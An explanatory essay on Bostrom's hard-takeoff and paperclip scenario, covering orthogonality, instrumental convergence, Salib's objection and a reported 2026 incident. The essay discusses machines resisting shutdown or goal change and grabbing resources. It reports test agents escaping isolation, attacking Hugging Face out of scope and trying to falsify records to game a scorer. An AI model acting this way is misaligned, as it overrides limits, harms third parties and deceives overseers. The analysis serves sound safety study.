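# Bostrom's hard takeoff: how an AI with an arbitrary goal might make itself superintelligent

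## The scenario and its history

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which a machine of roughly human intelligence becomes a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and directed it until it closed in 2024, has written about hard takeoffs since 1997. In his best-known illustration, a machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips undergoes a hard takeoff and becomes intelligent enough to devote the whole planet to making them.

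In rough outline, a manufacturer builds an AI to run a paperclip factory and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI orders wire, schedules the machines and writes software well enough to revise parts of its own program. A better planner would get more paperclips out of the same factory, so the AI revises itself. The new version is a better programmer, so it finds improvements that the old one missed, and finds them sooner. Some days later it surpasses every human at research, strategy and persuasion, but its goal is still to make paperclips. It designs production machinery that no engineer has thought of, acquires the means to build it, and stops anyone from switching it off. The AI does not hate people, but they use land, metal and energy that could go into paperclips, and they might interfere.

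This version of the scenario combines parts of several texts. The ending comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The middle, in which the AI revises itself, follows *Superintelligence*, a short essay Bostrom wrote for the website Edge in 2009. The AI that manages a factory appears in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

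A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake (Bostrom also writes "top goal" and "supergoal"), while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because that helps with the final goal. In the story, paperclips are the final goal and greater intelligence is an instrumental one. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same work better. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by that loop. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, however long it takes. In his book, Bostrom calls a hard takeoff a "fast takeoff". The economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky called it "foom" in their long blog debate, where they disagreed about how likely it was.

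### Narrow goals and narrow abilities

A machine can be narrow in its goal or in its abilities, and the scenario depends on this distinction. The paperclip machine has a narrow goal, but by the end its abilities are extremely broad, because it has to understand metallurgy, computer science, logistics and the people who might stop it.

Bostrom uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of a machine that is not a superintelligence, because it was smart only within chess and even there was not vastly better than the best humans. He also excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He grants that superintelligence confined to one domain deserves study but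 leaves it aside.

So a narrow goal is no evidence of narrow ability. Bostrom finds it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal as its only one. The definition does not settle the separate question of whether a machine could start out good at designing AI and little else, then broaden its abilities from there.

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the paperclip goal illustrates the claim that artificial minds need not share human motives, and the machine that has the goal is already superintelligent. Bostrom lists the claim about a sudden transition separately, and he does not say there that the paperclip goal causes the rise in intelligence. The popular version of the story adds that step, in which a machine of modest intelligence with an arbitrary goal makes itself more intelligent because doing so serves the goal.

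### Good, Vinge and the seed

The core of the argument is older than Bostrom's work. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

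Good's reasoning is neat but covers little. He begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so he does not explain how a weaker one would get started. He shows that a further improvement is possible, but not that the improvements would stay large. If each were half the size of the one before, the process could run forever without the total gain reaching twice the first improvement. He also doesn't say how long the explosion would take, so his argument fits one lasting thirty years as well as one lasting a weekend.

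In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" for the point past which he thought older ways of predicting the future would stop working. Bostrom cited Vinge in 2003, but used "singularity hypothesis" more specifically, for the possibility that superintelligence emerges suddenly.

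In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. A seed AI needs only enough skill at improving its own design to begin the process, whereas Good's machine must already surpass humans at everything. This makes the scenario easier to start, but self-improvement must then produce all the abilities that Good assumed from the outset.

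### Bostrom's statements from 1997 to 2014

Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998), was mainly about when superintelligence would arrive. Writing in 1997, he set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and extrapolated from the growth of computing power to estimate when machines would reach that speed. Only a short passage near the end covers what would happen after AI reached human level. He wrote that there would then be a "positive feedback loop" in which AIs help to build better AIs, which help to build better ones still.

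Bostrom gave several supporting reasons, which work at different speeds. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make the same AI think faster. If speed doubled every eighteen months, a human-level AI would run eight times as fast after four and a half years. Bostrom called a mind with about human abilities that runs much faster, after a few such doublings, "weak superintelligence". Copying is quicker, because once one AI masters a field, others can load its program and have the same mastery at once, without training. He also expected funding to surge as the payoff came into view. He concluded that superintelligence would become feasible "not long" after human-level AI, but did not mention a timescale of days.

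In a 2005 postscript to this paper, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed the lower of his two estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript, he added that by outlining "the case for" superintelligence he had not meant to deny that there was a case against it, and that, all things considered, he gave less than a 50% probability to its arrival by 2033. Readers of Bostrom often confuse this estimate of when superintelligence will arrive with the separate question of how fast the last stage of its development will go.

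Bostrom added the short timescale in 2003. It seemed to him much harder to get from the technology of the day to human-level AI than from there to superintelligence. Human-level AI might therefore take a long time to arrive, but superintelligence might follow quickly, in "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He says a superintelligence could improve itself by creating better hardware and changing its own source code. He gives little support for "days". The paper contains no model of the process and no estimate of how long one round of improvement takes, and Bostrom says a "cartoonish sketch" is the most he can offer in a few pages.

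By 2009 Bostrom had adopted the term "seed" for a sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable machine that "applies its wits to create a smarter version of itself". That version does the same, and each cycle is faster than the one before, until radical superintelligence arrives within "weeks, hours". This is the most explicit mechanism in his early writing and the shortest timescale. He introduces it as "one type of scenario" and allows in the next paragraph that the transition might instead be gradual and "multi-polar", with several centres of power. He does assert, without describing any particular mechanism, that going from human level to superintelligence is likely to be much quicker than reaching human level. He does not choose between a couple of decades, many decades and centuries for reaching human level.

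The 2014 book turned these remarks into a theory. It sorts takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes, hours or days. The "weeks" of 2009 fall between moderate and fast. The book treats the speed of a takeoff as the ratio of the effort put into improving a system to the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom judges a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one but does not rule it out, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes the book as arguing from modest assumptions that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable", though "inevitable" overstates what Bostrom wrote about speed.

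### What Bostrom holds in 2026

In 2009, Bostrom did not think human-level AI was imminent. In September 2025, he told the *London Standard* that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" it (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

In his main recent statement, the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them and that ageing and disease will kill them otherwise. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy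 when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

That number was widely repeated, often without its conditions. The calculation counts only the interests of existing people and leaves out future generations, whose loss is the central concern in most writing on extinction, including much of Bostrom's own. It also assumes that a superintelligence that does not kill everyone will deliver the medicine. In the paper's more elaborate models, which add safety progress and discounting, the best course is often to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom was still defending the longevity estimate in November 2026, when he called it "a quite conservative lower bound" on a podcast, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says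 AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*.

Bostrom's 2003 paper introducing the paperclip example already recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued then that it could protect humanity from other dangers, above all weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. His emphasis on the lifespans of existing people is new, but his position has changed less than press accounts suggest. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, described him as now heading in the opposite direction.

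Bostrom has said less about takeoff speed, and his remarks are mixed. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he concedes that there may be a more continuous process of advances and deployments, and explains the single launch as a simplification. Interviewed in Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, he called developments in some ways more positive than one might have feared, because AI systems have improved year by year and people have had time to take the prospect seriously. He contrasted this with a sudden discovery that led to superintelligence in a very short time. These remarks do not withdraw his older claim, which was always about what happens after AI reaches human level. He also still considers the fast scenario. Among the ways a pause could backfire, he lists a build-up of unused computing power and algorithms that produces "explosive advances"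 once the pause ends.

His advice is hard to apply to the fastest kind of hard takeoff, though. He favours a pause after AGI exists, and he expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of that pause, while researchers study the real system and raise its capabilities slowly. This requires the builders to control how fast the system's capabilities grow for at least that long. A seed AI that went from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon would leave no time for the pause, unless its builders had already prevented it from improving itself.

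Bostrom still thinks a superintelligent AI could have an arbitrary goal. In the 2026 NDTV interview *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, he said that current AI systems discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers, but that their motivation to act on their conclusions is "a separate component". A clever psychopath, for example, may have read all the philosophy and still not care.

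### The six links

Muehlhauser (2012) divides the argument into three claims: that human-level AI is reasonably likely this century, that an intelligence explosion would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Most of the difficulty is hidden in the second claim. Six things have to be true for the paperclip story to happen as told.

1. **A fixed final goal that favours self-improvement.** The machine has to keep its goal while it changes nearly everything else about itself, and becoming more intelligent has to be a good way of serving that goal.
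2. **Enough skill to begin.** It must be able to find real improvements to its own design, and those improvements must eventually reach well beyond the design of AI, to strategy, engineering and dealing with people.
3. **Returns that keep growth going.** Each gain in intelligence has to make further gains achievable at a rate that does not fade away, even as the easy improvements run out.
4. **A short enough loop.** Devising an improvement, implementing it and checking that it works must take very little time. With a loop of six months, ten rounds take five years, however good each round is.
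5. **A lead over rivals and overseers.** The system has to pull ahead of other AI systems and of the people responsible for it before they catch up or shut it down.
6. **Conversion of intelligence into physical control.** Software on a server makes no paperclips. In 2003 Bostrom relied here on mature molecular manufacturing, a technology for building things with atomic precision that he expected a superintelligence to develop quickly.

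The links matter to different parts of the story. Human engineers could run the improvement loop for their own reasons, so a takeoff could happen without the first link, though the resulting system might not have the goal of making paperclips. If only the fourth fails, the outcome may be the same but come after years of visible warning. If only the fifth fails, several powerful systems exist at once, which is the multi-polar outcome that Bostrom allowed for in 2009. Without the third, there is no explosion because the machine improves itself for a while and then levels off.

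## Why a machine with an arbitrary goal would want to become more intelligent

The machine in the paperclip story starts with a trivial goal and sets out to make itself more intelligent. This makes sense only if a highly intelligent machine can keep a trivial goal, and if extra intelligence is worth the resources needed to gain it for a machine with such a goal. Bostrom argued for both points in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and his instrumental convergence thesis is about what it would do to pursue them.

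### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, a definition that doesn't restrict what the ends are. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis requires only that such a planner can have peculiar goals.

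David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support. If Hume was right, nothing a machine learned about the world could by itself replace its goal. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

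There are caveats. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A machine has a goal only if the goal is connected to the process that makes its decisions. And a machine that could rewrite itself and whose main goal was to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is only about which agents are logically possible. Bostrom notes that it does not show that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. It also does not show that a superintelligence is likely to have a strange goal. He separately claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal as code, but much less obvious for systems that learn their behaviour from human writing and feedback.

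### The instrumental convergence thesis

The second thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar case in 2008 and called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

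Bostrom lists five such goals. To see how the reasoning works, suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible.

- **Self-preservation.** A machine without power calculates nothing. It need not value its own existence to have a reason to stay switched on.
- **Keeping the goal unchanged.** Suppose its engineers plan to make it calculate the decimals of some other number instead. The machine judges the plan by the goal it has now, and by that standard the change is bad, because fewer decimals of pi will result. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity".
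- **Cognitive enhancement.** A better mathematician might find a faster method.
- **Better technology.** More efficient chips produce more digits from the same electricity.
- **More resources.** Every extra computer adds digits, and so does anything that could become a computer, which is why Bostrom thinks such a machine might expand without limit.

The machine values these five things only because each helps it calculate more digits. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software, because an exact copy with the same goal would still calculate the digits even if the original is destroyed. The argument for keeping the goal applies only to final goals, since the machine would drop a subgoal that had stopped being useful.

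Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its final goal. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Others might dislike its goal and reward it for changing. It might have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of the goal might use more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. People also let their values drift, and Bostrom thinks this is often because they do not know exactly what their values are.

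### When greater intelligence pays

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not want to be more intelligent. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little expertise of its own. Learning takes time and effort, and a bigger mind needs more storage and processing. Some goals involve being ignorant of certain facts. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, where it attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

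Whether the pi machine should upgrade itself depends on how long the upgrade takes, how much faster it makes the machine, and how much time the machine has left. Suppose it has *T* days left and could spend *d* of them on an upgrade that multiplies its speed by *k*. The upgrade would change its total output from *T* days' worth of digits at its old speed to *k*(*T* − *d*) days' worth. If the upgrade takes 100 days and doubles its speed, a machine with 1,000 days left would get 1,800 days' worth instead of 1,000, so it should upgrade. A machine with 150 days left would get 100 days' worth instead of 150, so it should start calculating at once.

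The case for self-improvement is therefore strongest when the goal is open-ended and the gains are large. Bostrom claims that cognitive enhancement would be very valuable "at least in this special case", where the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. So the motive depends partly on the rest of the hard takeoff argument. A machine that expected its improvements to run out quickly, or expected rivals to keep pace, would have much less reason to start. A factory AI with a daily quota and a team of human engineers to consult might have almost no reason to improve itself.

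Even a machine with a limited goal could keep finding uses for resources. Bostrom considers one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued.

### Moral reflection

Many people's first reaction to the paperclip machine is that anything so intelligent would notice that its goal was silly. The philosopher Steve Petersen turned this reaction into a careful argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He tried to show, mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts, that a superintelligence might well be ethical.

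He starts with how vague the paperclip goal is. It is unclear whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap in use, or if no paper is left for it to clip. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but never all of them, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by seeking coherence. It can fill in a vague goal by making its beliefs, plans and possible goals fit together, much as a person works out what they "really" want from life without consulting a fixed rule. This responds to the argument that a final goal can't be learned because learning needs a standard of correctness. If the machine revises its goal to meet some further standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it has not learned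 anything.

A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self, which is roughly Bostrom's point about keeping the goal unchanged. But software can copy, split and merge, so a machine's future self isn't sharply distinct from a separate descendant that shares its goal. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine should see its human designers as predecessors in the same chain and interpret its goal in light of theirs. They presumably wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the machine looks for a goal that coheres with everyone's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

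The backward step is the weak one, and Petersen says it is his own addition to Bostrom's premises. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because it will then get more of what it now values, but it has no similar reason to adopt what its makers valued. Salib (2024) uses humans to make a related point in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Natural selection produced human desires by favouring reproduction. People have known this since Darwin, but they still care more about not starving than about how many descendants they will have.

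Petersen also admits that his argument does not apply to simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing left to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

A related objection is that Bostrom defines intelligence too narrowly. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need the kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on its goals, and that such a machine might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, reply that many generally intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflection leading them to abandon their goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the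 website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI might well revise itself, but in ways that people would not like. Reflection does improve some people, but a serial killer who becomes more disciplined need not become kinder.

Reflection might change a machine's goal, but we have no good reason to expect the change to go in a particular direction. Still, this possibility makes the paperclip story less convincing than it seems, because a goal as vague as "make paperclips" might turn into something else as the machine worked out what the goal meant.

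### Motivation and other kinds of mind

Some critics complain that Bostrom doesn't distinguish carefully enough between having a goal and being motivated to pursue it. A smoker can have the goal of quitting and do nothing about it. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in some sense, but it seems odd to call it motivated. If something can have a goal without being motivated to pursue it, then we can't infer much about how hard a machine will pursue a goal from the fact that it was given one.

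Bostrom's caveat about decision-making partly answers this. He counts a machine as having a goal only if the goal governs what it does, so the smoker's unused resolution would not count. The argument also doesn't require the machine to have feelings or urges. Salib says in a footnote that everything he writes about an AI's fears and beliefs can be metaphorical, as long as the system acts as if it had them.

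A drawback of this answer is that whether a machine has a final goal depends on its behaviour, and is hard to tell from its instructions. The missile also shows that steering towards an outcome is not enough to give a system Bostrom's five instrumental goals. It does not try to stop anyone from dismantling it in the hangar, because nothing in its program represents the hangar, the engineer or itself. To have those goals, a system must be able to model itself and its surroundings, and to choose among a wide range of actions.

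The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a broader objection in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), arguing that Bostrom treats every intelligent system as a reward maximiser, a machine that chooses whatever will bring it the highest score. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself and outgrowing its earlier form as it interacts with a changing environment. Such a mind has no fixed goal to protect, so Goertzel sees the paperclip problem as a problem with one way of building AI. He also thinks Bostrom's arguments often show that a terrible outcome is possible but are then discussed as if they showed it is likely.

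Goertzel is right about the second point, at least about orthogonality. His first point is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if reward maximisers are one kind of mind among many, somebody could still build one, and there are commercial reasons to build something close to it. In a disagreement described by Bales and colleagues, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that systems which pursue goals competently are very useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or goal pursuit may emerge unintentionally in training. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler replies that advanced AI doesn't need goals of this kind and that developers would do better to build it without them. Goertzel does not dispute the speed of takeoff, and expects the step from a human-level machine to a world-transforming one to take significantly less than 16 years.

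Bales and colleagues sensibly argue that we should focus on the goals future systems will actually have, which training methods, technical limits and human intentions will narrow down considerably. Even if a thesis is true of most possible goals, we may learn little from it about the few that someone builds into an AI. Some critics' arguments have the same problem. The philosopher Gallow found that only some of the supposed convergent goals hold up, but he assumed that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and nobody makes an AI that way.

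### Salib's objection

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts Bostrom's two theses and uses them against the idea of self-improvement. He argues that if people should worry about creating a more capable machine whose goals they cannot control, so should a machine that is thinking of creating one. Two items on Bostrom's list therefore conflict, because cognitive enhancement helps the machine achieve its goal but may produce a successor with a different goal.

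Salib imagines a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and realises its mistake when the new system starts taking apart the paperclip AI's hardware. Giving the successor the same goal could prevent this, unless the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "paperclips that I make". A successor with that goal would count only its own paperclips, so it would compete with the original. The original AI could instead tie both systems to a shared score, or retrain itself so that there is only ever one system.

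Salib thinks even this fails because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system rewarded for one thing learns to pursue another that accompanied it in training. Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips. It might have learned to value bending metal, with paperclips as a by-product. It then trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster. Casting earns the successor more reward, so it learns to value casting. The factory owner gets more paperclips, but the result is a failure by the original AI's goal, because the successor uses up metal without bending it.

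Misgeneralisation occurs in practice. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. They then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. An AI that retrained itself would run the same kind of risk, and it might not be able to undo the damage because, as Salib wrote in a forum version of the paper, the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. To stop retraining in time, the AI would probably have to read its own learned goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

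He considers two easier routes. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal refers to itself, every copy is a rival. It could also build faster hardware, which he accepts is less risky. But that might require something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory, and a much faster mind might still develop new priorities.

Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and controlling its successor's goals. If it can control those goals before it sees the danger, it never has a reason to pause. He thinks this order is unlikely, because most people can follow the argument for the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the control problem. So he predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

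Salib's objection is good, but it works better against some machines than others. It is weakest against the classic paperclip machine, whose goal is a short explicit formula, because that machine could check whether its successor contained the same formula. It is also weak against modest improvements, such as rewriting a program to give the same answers ten times faster. It applies most to trained systems, whose goals neither people nor the systems themselves can read.

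A machine might upgrade itself even if it could not be sure that its successor would keep its goal. Suppose again that the pi machine has 1,000 days left and the upgrade takes 100 days, but that it gets no more digits if the upgrade changes its goal. If the upgrade doubles its speed, it should accept as long as the chance of keeping its goal is above about 56%. If the upgrade makes it ten times faster, about 11% is enough. An intelligence explosion promises far larger gains, so a machine that only counted expected digits might upgrade even if it would very probably lose its goal. It would do better still to solve the control problem first and upgrade afterwards, but it would not have time if its owners planned to replace it next year.

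If some AIs are cautious about their successors and others don't care, the ones that don't care will improve themselves first.

The most practical reply to Salib's argument is that developers probably won't consult an AI about whether to improve it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn’t taking over the world be easier than recursively …* says that once AIs are capable of self-improvement, "their makers will have them do it", and that this has in some ways already started. Salib recognizes the difficulty and warns that humans could push AI past human level themselves. He speculates that AIs that feared this might sabotage the research. He also exempts narrow tools that people use to improve AI, since these have no goals to protect. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that every capable machine with a goal would improve itself as soon as it could, but a much weaker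 reason to expect that the improvement won't happen.

### Final goals in trained systems

In 2012 Bostrom described a superintelligence whose designers engineer its goal system to stably pursue a goal they set. Developers do not write goals into today's leading systems this way. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and gets a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts the system to do better next time. The reward is part of the training process, and the trained system has a set of learned tendencies that may or may not add up to a goal.

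Training can easily give a system goals its developers did not want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In another experiment, a system learned to collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection, but it kept picking up shields in places without monsters.

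Salib gives three reasons to expect AI systems, by default, to learn goals other than the ones they were trained for. First, many goals fit the training environment equally well, so a system will probably find a wrong one first and build on it. Second, abstract goals are hard to plan around. It is much easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast than about reproductive fitness. Third, developers discard systems that visibly pursue the reward itself, which leaves the ones that learned something else. Salib adds that the learned goals would probably look less coherent to humans than "bend metal".

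Systems can acquire goals that nobody chose, which makes the arbitrary goal in the paperclip story more plausible. But a loose set of tendencies, each triggered by different circumstances, is very different from a single final goal that a system would protect through a complete redesign. An AI agent built on a language model also gets a new task with each set of instructions. It may work very persistently on that task without having any aim that carries over to the next one.

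### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the records. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

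OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent was instructed to complete its task by one specified method and warned that it would fail otherwise. The test's creators estimate that the specified method cannot work in 30 to 40% of cases.

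Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the task as intended, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

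This is an example of instrumental reasoning by real systems. The agents had a narrow assignment with a definite end, and nobody gave them the goal of breaking into a company. To get a passing score, they acquired access, built shared tools, coordinated with each other and tried to falsify their own records. According to the report, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. That seems right but incomplete, because the agents were breaking the task's rules to get the score that was supposed to show they had done the work.

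Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit a simple score maximiser. Several agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the others. Sometimes they had little to lose, since the agents recruiting them looked for those with little budget left, and told one that its score was already lost. Still, Salib expected copies with self-centred goals to become rivals, and these copies mostly cooperated. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigators had agreed a scope with OpenAI that did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

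The investigators' account of the motives also calls for some caution. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and could conceivably have misled them.

The incident is much weaker evidence about lasting goals. Everything the agents did to get a score is consistent with a goal that came from their instructions and would have ended with the run. To show that a model has a final goal in Bostrom's sense, someone would have to show it pursuing the same outcome under quite different instructions, or resisting when developers tried to train the goal away. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse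 in other circumstances. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have done after getting the score they were pursuing.

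## How skill at designing AI could turn into general superintelligence

At the start of the paperclip story, the factory AI is a competent programmer, and by the end it is better than every human at strategy, engineering and persuasion. Bostrom's 2014 book explains this change by arguing that a machine good enough at improving AI can give itself whatever other abilities it lacks. A motive for self-improvement alone does not explain it.

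### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom names six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: improving intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and doing economically productive work. A machine that does one of these well enough has the corresponding "superpower". He singles out the first, "intelligence amplification", because a machine that has it can acquire the other five. For example, a machine that designs AI brilliantly but misreads people could write a module that predicts how people react, or train a successor that understands them better. In Bostrom's terms, social skill is within the machine's "indirect reach".

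Bostrom accepts that a young seed AI might resemble a stereotypical nerd, strong in mathematics and programming but weak at politics. In his scenario, human programmers do most of the work at first, and the intelligence explosion begins once the AI is better at AI design than they are. An AI that was a brilliant strategist but had no talent for programming might instead arrange for human researchers to make it more intelligent.

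However, a machine has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so at most one machine can have each superpower. A seed AI that has just overtaken its own programmers falls far short of this. It might outperform the forty people in its laboratory and still discover less than the thousands of researchers elsewhere. Bostrom's claim that intelligence amplification leads to all the other superpowers is therefore most plausible for a machine that has already improved itself a great deal, and it explains less about how that improvement begins.

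Bostrom also argues from evolution that human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other animals, yet people dominate the planet, so a machine with much greater intelligence could be extremely powerful. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as a man is to a mouse, or it might be more like an elephant to a mouse. A participant in the group's discussion asks whether the decisive change was general intelligence or something more specific, such as a better way to store and pass on information. If it was something specific, we can't assume that every gain in intelligence makes a mind broader.

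### What a machine could change about itself

A machine could work on several parts of itself, and each kind of change depends on something that it can't produce just by thinking.

| What it changes | What it might gain | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary code around the AI model | Faster running, better tools and memory | Tests that show the new code works |
| Architecture and learning algorithm | More ability from the same computing power | Trial training runs and a way to score them |
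| Training data | Skills it lacks | Correct answers from people, experiments or an accurate simulator |
| Hardware | More and faster thinking | Chips, electricity and money |
| Number of copies | More work done at once | Computers to run the copies and a way to combine their results |

In his 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. He added that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more, though they are harder to predict. Changes to ordinary code are the easiest to check, because the AI can compare the old and new versions by running them on the same inputs. But making a program faster without changing its answers does not teach it anything about other subjects, such as chemistry or people.

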